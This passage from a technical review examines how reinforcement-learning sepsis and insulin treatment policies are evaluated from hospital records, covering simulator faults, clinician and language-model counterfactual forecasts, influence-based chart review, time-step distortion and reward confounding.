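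When all five roll-outs end in survival but the patient died, that alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong. If a correct model gave a patient a 90% chance of survival, all five roll-outs would end in survival 59% of the time, and one in ten such patients would still die. The medical notes make the predicted survival implausible here, because they describe a cause of death that the policy couldn't affect.

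### Checking the suspicions on the whole dataset

To find out why so many simulated courses ended early, Ji and colleagues first simulated courses under the doctors' own policy, so that any difference from the real ones would come from the model. The lengths of the real courses followed a bell-shaped distribution, with many cut off at 20 steps. Among the simulated courses, short ones were the most common, and the number fell steadily as length increased.

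The cause was a rule in the data preparation that cut off any stay at 20 steps and added a final transition to survival or death, based on the patient's condition at 90 days. Every patient still in the data at step 20 therefore appeared to finish the stay then. The model doesn't track which step a patient is in, so it spread these artificial endings over the whole stay.

Suppose a state occurs 100 times. In 10 of those cases the patient is at step 20, and all 10 finish. In the other 90 the patient is at an earlier step, and three finish. The model learns a 13% chance of finishing from that state, four times the true 3.3% for patients at an earlier step. After five steps in that state, half the simulated patients have finished, compared with 16% of real ones.

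In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues reported a close match in average stay length, but this did not reveal the excess of short stays because an excess of long stays can offset it in the average. Early endings also affect the score, because discounting makes a survivor's reward larger the sooner the stay ends.

The second check concerned rare treatments. In the heart-surgery patient's state, all six patients who received the recommended combination survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the usual care. The model therefore rated the rare treatment higher. But if the rare treatment were no better than usual care, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. When a state has several rare treatments, at least one is likely to have no deaths by chance. The AI Clinician's rule of dropping any treatment seen fewer than five times did not exclude this one, which had one patient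 more than the minimum.

The problem was common. In the 100 states where doctors chose the recommended treatment least often, they chose it an average of 6.4 times per state (1.5% of the time), compared with 154.5 times (35.7%) for the most common treatment. These states contained 26.2% of all training transitions. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, and in 49 the dose was large (above the median for patients who received any).

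The third check concerned patients discharged while on vasopressors. Among the 8,271 training trajectories that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended on a vasopressor. Among roll-outs with the same ending, 52.8% did, and 31.2% ended on a large dose. The model may allow this because the data record the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who received the drug briefly and then stabilised appears to have left while taking it. Stays that the program cut off added to the problem. Among the 1,714 such training trajectories whose patients survived, 10.3% ended on a vasopressor.

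The gap between 4.9% and 52.8% combines model error with a difference in policy, because the training trajectories followed the doctors' choices and the roll-outs followed the learned policy. A policy that gives vasopressors more often will have more discharges on vasopressors even if the model is accurate. Roll-outs under the doctors' policy, like those in the first check, would have separated the two causes.

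### What surprising cases can tell a clinician

Ji and colleagues chose patients who were surprising in some way, but such patients may hardly affect the estimated value. If three patients out of 10,000 share a starting state and the model predicts that all three survive when all would die, the error adds only 0.06 points to an estimate on a scale from −100 to 100. Rare starting states are also likely to appear on the list by chance, because an average of three real outcomes varies widely. Influence is the better criterion for finding the individual records that an estimate depends on.

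Looking for surprising results is better than the influence method at exposing faults that many records share. The cut-off rule affected every long stay, so deleting any one of them would have changed almost nothing, and the influence method would not have flagged it. Ji and colleagues found the fault by reading the clinical notes of two patients, for whom a discharge after four hours looked absurd.

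These faults don't directly make the AI Clinician's published value wrong, because that value came from WIS, which doesn't use simulated courses. The model's faults influenced the policy instead, which the researchers had chosen because it did well in that model. A reader could therefore see the findings as a strong reason to doubt the policy's vasopressor recommendations. If the value had been estimated by roll-outs from the same model, the findings would be a reason to reject the value too.

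Ji and colleagues reviewed two patients in detail and already suspected flaws in the model. They didn't correct the faults and repeat the process, so we don't know whether the next policy would have been better, or whether its roll-outs would have seemed plausible despite other errors. A useful test would be to have clinicians try to tell real courses from simulated ones without labels. If they couldn't, that would support the model, at least for the care that clinicians know. The result would be less informative about a treatment that doctors gave six times in 632.

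Newer simulators need the same checks, and some design choices make those checks harder. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) builds its simulator from 20,092 MIMIC-IV stays. It uses the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and covers the period from 24 hours before to 48 hours after sepsis onset. The simulator returns the average predicted next state, so the same history and treatment always lead to the same response. A clinician reading such a course would see the typical response but not a less common one, such as a deterioration that occurs in one patient in twenty.

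## Adding clinicians' judgements to the value estimate

A clinician can check a model's prediction by reading a simulated patient course, but she can also make the prediction herself. The invented patient with pneumonia received fluid and no vasopressor in her first four hours. A clinician who reads the patient's chart up to that point can estimate her chance of survival if the doctors had started norepinephrine at once. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, call such an estimate a counterfactual annotation. Unlike rejecting a flagged record, which removes information from the data, an annotation adds information about a treatment the patient never received. It can therefore fill a gap in overlap, whereas influence analysis can only identify such a gap.

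### Why forecasts can't go in as extra patients

The obvious approach is to add each forecast to the data as another patient. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented sepsis patients, 800 are mildly ill and 200 severely ill, and the policy is never to treat anyone. The records contain 240 untreated mild patients with an average return of 90. If doctors treated all 200 severe patients, WIS estimates the policy's value at 90, but its true value is 60. The average return under the doctors' own decisions is 76.

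Now a clinician reviews the 200 severe patients and estimates that 20% would have survived without treatment, so each forecast is a return of $0.2 \times 100 - 0.8 \times 100 = -60$. Adding the forecasts as new patients gives a dataset of 1,200 rows, 400 of them severe, which raises the share of severe patients from a fifth to a third. The estimate is then $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 90 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 = 40$, which is 20 points too low even though every forecast is right.

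In Tang and Wiens's example, two patient conditions are equally common and every policy has a value of 0.5. Adding one correct annotation as a new patient produces an estimate of 2/3.

### Sharing one patient's weight

Tang and Wiens keep the mix of patients fixed by giving each patient a total weight of 1 and dividing it between the real outcome and the forecasts. Write $w_i^a$ for the share that patient $i$ gives to treatment $a$. Write $c_i^a$ for the patient's actual return if $a$ is the treatment received, and for the forecast otherwise. The shares change how often the data contain information about each treatment, so the behaviour policy has to change too:

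$$\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\bar w(a\mid s,a')\,\pi_b(a'\mid s), \qquad \hat V_i=\sum_{a} w_i^{a}\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s_i)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s_i)}\,c_i^{a}$$

Here $\bar w(a \mid s,a')$ is the average share given to treatment $a$ among patients in state $s$ who received $a'$. The estimate is the average of $\hat V_i$ over all patients.

Suppose each severe patient's weight is split equally between the real outcome and the forecast. The new behaviour policy then leaves severe patients untreated half the time, so the forecast has a ratio of 2 and each severe patient contributes $0.5 \times 2 \times (-60) = -60$. The 800 mild patients contribute an average of 90 as before, and the estimate is $0.8 \times 90 - 0.2 \times 60 = 60$, the true value. A different split gives the same answer here because the forecast's ratio rises as its share falls.

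If clinicians annotate every alternative treatment and all the shares are equal, the formula simplifies to $\hat V_i = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s_i)\, c_i^a$. The doctors' probabilities cancel, so errors in the estimated behaviour policy no longer affect the estimate. The name "equal shares" is misleading, because if the policy always recommends a treatment that the patient didn't receive, the patient's real outcome is multiplied by zero and the forecast determines the whole contribution.

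### Biased, noisy and missing forecasts

The estimate is unbiased if every treatment the policy would choose appears in either the records or the annotations, and if the forecasts are right on average for each state and treatment. The first condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary overlap.

When forecasts are wrong by $\varepsilon(s,a)$ on average, the bias of the estimate is the average of $\delta(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)$ over the treatments the policy would choose, where

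$$\delta(s,a) = 1 - \frac{\bar w(a\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}$$

is the fraction of the information about treatment $a$ that comes from forecasts. For untreated severe patients $\delta = 1$, so the clinician's error goes into the estimate undiluted. If she believes that 40% would survive untreated, each forecast is −20 and the estimate rises from 60 to 68.

That is still below the doctors' 76. For the policy to match the doctors, she would have to forecast 60% survival without treatment, the same as with treatment. A researcher could report this break-even forecast alongside the estimate. Clinicians who disagree about whether survival without treatment is 10% or 40% would still agree that it isn't 60%, so the conclusion wouldn't depend on whose forecast the researcher uses.

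Random noise in the forecasts causes no bias, but it makes the estimate less precise. Tang and Wiens prove that the estimate varies no more than one from ordinary importance sampling if the shares are equal and the forecasts are accurate and no noisier than real outcomes.

Missing annotations are harder to handle. Ordinary importance sampling assigns a return of zero to a treatment with no data, so without any annotations the estimate would be 72. If clinicians annotate only some patients in a state, equal shares are impossible and the variance can increase. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the available forecasts to predict the missing ones. This can introduce bias, but it improved the estimates in their simulations.

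### What a clinician has to forecast during a long stay

For each annotation in a stay with many steps, the clinician has to forecast the patient's total future reward if doctors give the alternative treatment now and then follow the evaluation policy until the end. For the patient with pneumonia, that means imagining early norepinephrine and then seventeen more decisions by the policy. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that this may be impossible. They also consider an easier forecast, which assumes that doctors give the alternative treatment once and then continue with usual care. To correct for the difference, they use a model built from the records to estimate how much usual care and the policy differ. The value estimate then depends again on the kind of simulated patient in which Ji and colleagues found faults.

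With 25 treatments and 18 steps, full annotation would also require 216,000 forecasts for 500 patients. If the policy names one treatment per state and the shares are equal, one forecast per patient is enough. The estimate uses the patient's real rewards until the policy's choice first differs from the treatment given, and uses the forecast from then on.

This also shows how much of the estimate would be opinion. In the earlier example, doctors agreed with the policy 40% of the time at each of ten steps. If the only reward comes at the end, about one patient in 10,000 would contribute a real outcome, and 60% would contribute a forecast made at the first step, when the outcome is hardest to predict.

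Asking clinicians only about the policy's preferred treatment would reveal what the policy recommends. Tang and Wiens see an advantage in hiding the recommendation, because clinicians then have less opportunity to confirm what they already think of the policy. Adding questions about other treatments would preserve some of that advantage, but clinicians would have more questions to answer.

### The simulated experiments

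Tang and Wiens tested the method on the sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag had used. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 stays each, with simulated doctors who followed the best policy but chose at random 10% of the time, and then estimated the values of other policies. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. For a claimed improvement, the most important error in the table is rating a policy at least as good as the doctors when it is worse.

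| Method | Typical error (RMSE) | Worse policies rated at least as good as the doctors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling, no annotations | 0.113 | 33.7% | 76.8 |
| Annotations added as extra trajectories | 0.128 | 11.6% | 207.2 |
| Reweighted, forecasts assume the policy continues | 0.013 | 4.5% | 994.0 |
| Reweighted, forecasts assume usual care continues | 0.070 | 22.0% | 994.0 |
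| Same forecasts after correction | 0.028 | 4.2% | 994.0 |

Adding annotations as extra trajectories seems to do well in the third column, but it also rated 78.1% of the better policies as worse than the doctors. Reweighting greatly reduced the error, and the results hardly changed when Tang and Wiens added noise with a standard deviation of 1, half the reward range.

Effective sample size, shown in the last column, is not a reliable check on the forecasts. It was 994 in all three reweighted versions, although the error was five times larger in one than in another, because reweighting makes the weights nearly equal whether the forecasts are right or wrong. Leaving out one patient at a time would be just as uninformative, since each patient then contributes about a thousandth of the total. Leaving out all of one clinician's forecasts would be a better test.

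Tang and Wiens made the forecasts from the simulator's true values, with errors they chose, and no clinician took part, so their experiments test the arithmetic of the method. Averaging over many patients cancels random noise, but if most intensivists overrate early vasopressors, that error stays in the average however many of them the researcher asks.

### Forecasts inside a doubly robust estimate

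Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (*CANDOR*, 2024) looked for an estimator that tolerates such shared errors in one-step decisions. They considered using forecasts in the outcome model of a doubly robust estimate, in its correction, or in both. They proved that with biased forecasts, the estimate stays unbiased only if the forecasts are used in the outcome model alone. Real outcomes then correct the model's errors, including those from the forecasts.

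The proof assumes that the researcher knows the importance ratios and that doctors sometimes gave each treatment the policy would choose. The second assumption rules out the gaps in the records where annotations are most needed. If no severe patient went untreated, no real outcome can correct the forecast of 40% survival, and the estimate stays at 68.

Even a little overlap restores the guarantee, but a single estimate can still be far off. With the original 0.2% chance that doctors leave a severe patient untreated, about two datasets in three contain no such patient and give an estimate of 68. If a dataset contains one, the correction gives that patient a ratio of 500. The estimate then falls to 28 if the patient dies, or rises to 128 if the patient survives, which is more than any policy can score. Over many datasets these estimates average 60, as guaranteed, but a researcher has only one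 dataset, so the estimated value may again depend on a single heavily weighted patient.

In simulations of phone prompts for walking and of sepsis treatment, this estimator's error stayed fairly steady as the forecasts became more biased, while the error of the versions with forecasts in the correction grew. Bias in the forecasts increased error far more than noise did. Mandyam and colleagues then used MIMIC-IV records of patients who received intravenous potassium. They took the doctors' doses for patients without kidney disease as the behaviour policy and the doses for patients with kidney disease as the policy to evaluate. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the forecasts. With 100 forecasts, the estimator that used them only in the outcome model had the lowest error, and Tang and Wiens's original estimator had the highest. The researchers had to estimate both policies from the records, so the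 proof doesn't strictly apply to this test.

### When more forecasts make the estimate worse

Clinicians' time is expensive, so a researcher has to choose which patients to ask them about. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) worked out when a forecast is worth paying for with this estimator, which averages forecasts with real outcomes in the outcome model (*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*). A biased forecast makes the final estimate more variable but doesn't bias it.

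For one type of patient and one treatment, let $n_f$ be the number of real outcomes used to fit the model, $\sigma^2$ their variance, $\varepsilon$ the average error of the forecasts and $\Delta$ the forecasts' extra variance. The first forecast doesn't hurt if

$$\varepsilon^2 \le \big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\left(\frac{n_f+1}{n_f}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right)$$

This leaves out interactions between treatments, which the full method includes. Suppose ten patients received a rare treatment with a true survival rate of 20%, so $\sigma^2 = 6{,}400$, and the forecasts are as variable as real outcomes but overestimate survival by 15 percentage points. That error is 30 points on the return scale, well under the limit of about 84. But under the paper's formulas, adding five or six such forecasts is best, and adding 25 is slightly worse than adding none.

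To use this rule, a researcher has to know the clinicians' average error. Xiang and colleagues estimate it from a pilot study that compares forecasts with real outcomes. This comparison can't be made for a treatment nobody received. Their method reduced the mean squared error by about 21% in a simulated clinic with four invented sources of forecasts and by 11% in an education dataset with forecasts from language models.

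### Forecasts from language models

Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, used language models instead of clinicians to avoid the cost. They chose potassium and sodium replacement for hospital patients outside intensive care, a task with well-established guidelines and results that a blood test shows within hours. Five models received a summary of the patient's condition and a passage from a clinical reference work, and predicted the blood level three hours after a different dose. A fixed formula turned the prediction into a reward.

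The researchers first compared the predicted levels after the doses patients actually received with the levels in the records. They scored how well a model sorted results into categories such as below, within or above the normal range. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. This comparison tests forecasting quality, which Tang and Wiens's simulations did not. But it covers only doses that doctors chose, and a model that predicts the effects of those doses well may still be wrong about a dose doctors avoided.

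The forecasts helped most where overlap was poorest. When the records came from patients on low doses and the policy gave high doses, the forecasts cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the two groups were women and men, who received similar doses, the forecasts helped little. The improvement levelled off after about 700 potassium forecasts and 500 sodium forecasts, and averaging the forecasts of two models was no better than using the best one.

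These error figures need some caution. The reference value was the average reward of the patients who received high doses, and those patients probably differed from the low-dose patients in other ways, so part of the measured error may come from comparing different people. *APRIL* uses the outcome model without a correction because the researchers didn't know the importance ratios, so any error in the model's forecasts passes into the estimate. A blood level a few hours later is also much easier to predict than survival after a long stay with sepsis.

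### Whether anyone has tested clinicians' forecasts

Tang and Wiens left the quality of human annotations to future work. Three years later, Xiang and colleagues still list human annotations in fully real-world experiments as future work. No published study seems to have put clinicians' forecasts into an off-policy estimate and checked the result.

The closest evidence concerns patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to estimate how likely recovery would have been. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used those estimates to train and test prediction models. Of their 2,497 patients,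 1,429 had no usable outcome, mostly because doctors withdrew life support or another fatal complication came first. For each of these patients, three to five experts read a case summary and chose one of seven ranges for the probability that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive with continued treatment.

So clinicians can answer such questions for more than a thousand patients, but nobody can check whether the answers are correct. Shen and colleagues treat the answers as evidence of what experts believe and point out that experts can disagree about the same patient. When they trained their model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. The experts might have been wrong, or the patients they judged might differ from those with known outcomes in ways one model can't capture.

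Clinicians' forecasts are likely to contain some error. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) cites extensive research on experts' overconfidence in probability judgements, and warns that hindsight bias would distort how they assess past cases. A clinician who has read the whole chart knows how the patient fared. In the earlier example, 70% of patients like the woman with pneumonia would improve on norepinephrine, but perhaps only 40% of those who got worse on fluid would have. If researchers mainly collect forecasts for patients who did badly and let clinicians see the outcome, the forecasts may average 40% when the estimate needs 70%. Hiding everything recorded after the treatment decision would avoid this.

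The full chart up to the decision should stay visible to clinicians, because it may contain information missing from the recorded state. For example, a clinician who reads in a nursing note that the patient's skin was cold and mottled can account for this in her forecast. Forecasts could therefore reduce confounding that reweighting the records cannot remove. However, clinicians' experience comes from the same confounded practice as the records, so their forecasts may still be biased.

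Researchers could use old randomised trials to estimate the size of these errors. They could show clinicians the baseline charts of patients in one arm, ask how those patients would have done on the other arm's treatment, and compare the average forecast with the other arm's average outcome. Individual forecasts couldn't be checked, but randomisation makes the two groups comparable, and the estimator only needs the forecasts to be right on average.

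## What reviewing influential cases can and cannot detect

When a clinician reads the flagged records and finds nothing wrong, a claimed improvement looks more credible. That conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The estimated value depends on a small number of records.
2. The clinician sees those records.
3. She can recognise a record that shouldn't count as evidence.
4. If none of those records is bad, the estimate is sound.

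### Too few records, or too many

With importance sampling, an estimate often depends on a few records. In Pei and colleagues' sepsis study, three of the 500 patients probably held more than 90% of the weight. Three patients are too few to be strong evidence, even if their charts are accurate. If the policy's true survival rate were 70%, three equally weighted patients would all survive about a third of the time.

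The stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, has the opposite problem. It estimated a gain of 0.0101 from 44,894 patients, on a scale where one patient's reward could vary by about 1.5. If every patient counted equally, removing one would change the average by at most about 0.00003, or 0.3% of the gain. No record would reach a 5% threshold, so clinicians would have nothing to review and the estimate would look reliable under Gottesman and colleagues' rules. But most of the gain disappeared when the researchers changed the reward. Review is most useful between these extremes, when an estimate is based on enough patients to be fairly precise but a few of them can still change it substantially.

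The list of influential records can also omit ones that matter, such as those of two survivors who mask each other. Even when the right patient is listed, a reviewer needs to see two versions of her record side by side. The estimate uses a processed version, with a few dozen variables in four-hour steps, while the original chart has exact times, notes and every measurement. The original can look fine when the numbers used in the estimate are wrong, and the processed version doesn't show what the processing removed.

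### Faults that a single record can show

The estimate can be wrong even if every record is sound, because some faults aren't in any particular record. The table sorts common faults by whether the influence calculation would flag a record and whether a reviewer could see the fault in a patient's chart.

| Fault | Flagged by influence? | Visible in a chart? |
|---|---|---|
| False reading in a patient with few similar ones | Usually | Often, if other measurements contradict it |
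| False reading that makes a patient look ordinary | No | Rarely |
| Events in the wrong order because of fixed time steps | Rarely | Yes, in most charts, if the reviewer sees the original times |
| Treatment recorded inside the patient's state | No | No, but the list of variables shows it |
| Unmeasured confounding | Rarely | Sometimes, in the notes |
| Reward that mostly measures how ill patients were | No | No |
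| Treatment nobody received | No record exists | No |

The intensivist in the hypotension study found two probable faults of the first kind. A clinician or researcher can also find the faults in the third and fourth rows, but reviewing only influential patients is the wrong way to look for them, because a random chart or a list of variables would work just as well.

Luo and colleagues found two faults of this general kind when they rebuilt the standard sepsis data. One state variable was the fluid given during the current four hours, which is part of the treatment the policy is supposed to choose, so they removed it. The original processing had also joined the steps on either side of gaps in some patients' records as if no time had passed, so they excluded patients with such gaps. Someone reading one patient's blood pressure chart would have had little reason to suspect either fault.

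### Fixed time steps

Most studies divide a patient's stay into equal time steps before learning from it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 43 did this.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 mmol/L at 07:00 and 15 at 09:00. The nurse raises the insulin rate at 09:30, and by noon the glucose is 9. Many programs use measurements from the previous time step as the patient's state, so that the state doesn't include the effects of the treatment that follows it. With four-hour steps, the processed record then shows a patient with a glucose of 7 who receives more insulin and has an average glucose of 12 over the same four hours, so insulin appears to have raised the glucose.

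Frost and colleagues checked how often this happens in real intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, using the MIMIC-IV database. They looked for glucose measurements followed by a change in the insulin rate. When both fell in the same time step, processing reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases, and wider steps made the problem more common. Averaging within a step also hid many episodes of very low or very high glucose.

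Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who have type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the simulator they used in place of animal studies for testing insulin devices. The researchers changed it so that the time between decisions varied unpredictably, trained a program inside it to act as a competent clinician, and used that program to generate the records. They made one copy of the records with 10-minute intervals filled in and others with two-hour and four-hour steps. They then used three algorithms to learn policies from each version and tested every policy on the virtual patients.

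Policies learned from the original records usually beat the simulated clinician. Every policy learned from four-hour steps did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies learned from the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which used the same distorted records the policies were learned from, didn't reveal this. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the original records, but on the two-hour and four-hour versions it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

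Like the rule that cut off the AI Clinician's long stays, this fault affects too many records for an influence calculation to flag any one of them. But a reviewer who saw the exact times next to the four-hour version would probably notice the reversal in almost any patient's record.

The effect could be much larger or smaller in sepsis. Insulin acts within hours on one number, blood glucose, that staff measure often. Frost and colleagues also drew the times between decisions at random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, and they acknowledge that their simple environment may exaggerate the harm. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* found that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, which is consistent with their result. But it scored all its policies on records divided into steps, and that division could bias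 its estimates too.

### Confounding spread over many patients

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) warns that the bias against treatment in Ji and colleagues' example of sick and healthy patients can also arise within a single state if the model groups patients who are not equally ill into it.

Suppose a state contains 50 very sick and 50 moderately sick patients, and a high dose helps both groups. Doctors give the high dose to 40 of the very sick patients, of whom 16 die, and to 10 of the moderately sick, of whom one dies. The rest get the low dose, and five of the 10 very sick patients and six of the 40 moderately sick patients die. Mortality is 34% on the high dose and 22% on the low dose, although the high dose has lower mortality within each group.

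Removing one of the 17 deaths on the high dose changes its mortality only from 34% to 33%, so no single death has much influence. A clinician who reads one of these charts would find a familiar case, a very sick patient who died despite full treatment. She would have to compare it with a low-dose chart from the same state and judge whether the two patients were equally ill. Showing reviewers such pairs could help them spot confounding, if the charts contain what the state leaves out. The 2021 paper's remedy was to change how the model represents patients and to add the previous 12 hours of fluids and vasopressors to the state, because two patients with the same measurements can be in very different condition if only one has been treated.

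Another check compares whole groups of patients. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) borrows it from the statistics of observational studies. The check weights each patient by one over the estimated probability of the treatments they received. If those probabilities are right, patients who received different treatments should then be similar on average in age, blood pressure and so on.

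Spear and colleagues applied this to the standard sepsis data. On the test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. When they considered only fluids, which leaves five treatment options, the improvement lasted four steps. With 25 options at each step, there are 15,625 possible three-step sequences, so hardly any patients share a sequence and the weights become extreme. Capping or rescaling the weights seemed to restore balance later in the stay, but they traced this to the weights becoming nearly equal, which makes the comparison almost the same as the unweighted one. They conclude that either these studies carry a high risk of bias or the existing balance measures don't work for long stays.

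Calling the balance check a test for hidden confounding seems too strong. If a model predicts treatment correctly from the recorded variables, weighting will balance those variables even when doctors also acted on cold, mottled skin that nobody recorded. The check could detect this only if it also compared skin temperature. Passing it therefore can't rule out a missing variable, though failing it is a reason to doubt the estimate. The check would be more useful if it included variables that are in the hospital's records but not in the model, such as findings from nursing notes.

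Confounding sometimes shows up in the policy. Ren and Liao report in a conference abstract that a treatment model called MedDT lowers the vasopressor dose as lactate rises, which contradicts resuscitation guidelines. Lactate is a blood marker that usually rises when tissues get too little oxygen. A clinician who saw the dose fall as lactate rose would object immediately, but she could not have seen this pattern in any individual patient record.

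### A reward that measures how ill patients were

The stroke study used records from 20 South Korean hospitals to learn which anti-clotting drugs to give. The main outcome was a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With a conventional reward based on that score, FQE estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

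The researchers suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. They trained a model to predict each patient's score from 743 facts that didn't involve treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They treated the deterioration penalty the same way. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). A similar change to a reward based on one-year scores for 35,744 patients reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

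In principle, subtracting a prediction made from facts known on arrival can't change the difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients. The drop therefore suggests that FQE had counted some of the effect of severity as an effect of treatment. That could happen if the 421 variables in the patient's state left out part of the severity, or if the model fitted it badly. If the researchers retrained the learned policy for each reward, part of the drop may also come from the change in policy. They estimate that the adjustment could remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect, but correcting for that would raise 0.0025 only to about 0.0034.

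The study also used a standard sensitivity measure, the E-value, which is the strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had a high E-value of 18.37. But the researchers calculated it by exponentiating the ratio of the gain to its standard error, so a larger dataset would raise the E-value even if the gain stayed the same. They also conclude that the measure doesn't cover confounding that enters through the reward.

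Reading charts would have been no better. If a patient arrives with a severe stroke, receives intensive treatment and is badly disabled three months later, the record is accurate and the course is typical, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong. Clinicians could do more by reviewing the reward itself, judging whether it ranks two patients in the right order or whether treatment can affect the outcome. On clinical advice, Luo and colleagues replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital to tie the outcome more closely to the treatments. That advice didn't depend on finding a faulty chart. Zhao argues that studies should report how results change with the reward as a main analysis. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, Zhao takes this as evidence of a problem with the study's specification, not as grounds for choosing a best policy.

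### Treatments nobody received

If doctors never gave the recommended treatment to similar patients, there is no case to show clinicians. A researcher can still calculate a range for the policy's value. Suppose a policy makes one decision per patient, and for 15% of patients it recommends something no similar patient received. The other 85% have an estimated average return of 80 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they contribute 68 points. The remaining 15% could contribute anything from −15 to +15, so the policy's value lies between 53 and 83. If the doctors' average is 70, a researcher can't tell from the data whether the policy is better.

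Approving every existing chart wouldn't narrow that range. A clinician's forecast could, but then the claimed improvement would depend on her forecast.

### Clinicians as reviewers

Even when a chart can show a fault, a reviewer has to recognise it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how intensive-care physicians read difficult sepsis cases. It reports a large experiment that tested how physicians react to treatment advice from an AI system. None of them reviewed a value estimate, so it is only indirect evidence here.

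Sivaraman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate the value of the system's recommendations for 6,928 patients. Overall, the estimated value was 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' actual choices, with an interval from 1.22 to 4.61. It was 2.98 points lower than the doctors' for patients with abnormal values in at least five organ systems or other groups of tests, and 1.43 points lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Both of these intervals included zero, but each group's drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. A reviewer who saw only a few influential charts could easily miss a problem confined to one type of patient.

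The researchers then gave 228 physicians up to six written cases, all complex, and asked for the next four hours of treatment. Five experienced specialists had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's advice. Physicians who received no advice chose a top-rated option 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although following it every time would have led to a top-rated option only 31.8% of the time. These physicians seem to have adjusted bad recommendations towards better ones. But their improvement over physicians without advice wasn't statistically significant, and physicians moved towards the AI's exact plan by a similar amount whether the plan was good or poor.

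Physicians without advice collectively chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, from 14 to 16 options. This disagreement matters because the intensivist in the hypotension study judged records partly by assuming that the bedside doctors had acted sensibly. If competent specialists would treat one patient in seven or eight different ways, an unusual treatment is weak evidence of a recording error. Specialists may agree more about whether a blood pressure reading is false than about what to do next, but the experiment didn't test this.

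The cases also included examination findings and imaging, which many flagged records lack. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote the cases by hand and took these details from the discharge notes. Such details could explain a puzzling treatment. But hospital staff write a discharge note at the end of the stay, so a reviewer who reads the whole note learns how the patient fared.

Hindsight can distort a review, but a researcher can't hide everything after the treatment decision, because the reviewer has to judge whether the next recorded state was a likely result of the treatment. The researcher could ask her to write down the range of results she expects before showing her that state, and could hide everything later in the stay unless she needs it to check a suspected fault. It would also be sensible not to tell her whether removing the record would raise or lower the estimate, because a reviewer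 who dislikes the policy might otherwise reject the records that support it.

Time limits how many records a clinician can read. Physicians in the experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that speed, one clinician could review six flagged cases in about 11 minutes and all 346 evaluation stays in the hypotension study in about 10 hours. Reviewing all 6,928 of Sivaraman and colleagues' patients would take about 204 hours. The physicians read written summaries, and a full intensive-care chart would take longer.

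### An experiment to test review

A controlled test of review needs several reviewers, comparison cases and a policy whose true value is known. The hypotension study had none of these. The diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues used would be a good starting point, because a researcher can find any policy's true value by running it on the virtual patients. Diabetes specialists could review the cases.

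The researcher would prepare a set of evaluations, each claiming that a learned policy beats the simulated clinician. In half of them the claim would be true. In the rest it would be false because of a planted fault:

- one false glucose reading in a patient with few similar ones
- records divided into four-hour steps
- meals left out of the data, so that insulin given with food seems to raise glucose
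- a reward that ignores dangerously low glucose
- recommended doses that the simulated clinician almost never gave

Every reviewer would see the estimate, its interval and the effective sample size. Reviewers would also be randomly assigned to see the influential cases, the same number of random cases, or no cases. Each would then give a probability that the policy is better than the clinician. The group with random cases is important because reading any charts might help.

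Influential cases would probably help reviewers detect the false reading more than random cases would. Random cases might work as well for detecting problems with the four-hour steps, provided reviewers saw the original times. Neither should help much in detecting problems with the reward unless reviewers could also read its definition. Seeing realistic charts might also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. The researcher could check for this by comparing reviewers' stated probabilities with how often the claims were true.

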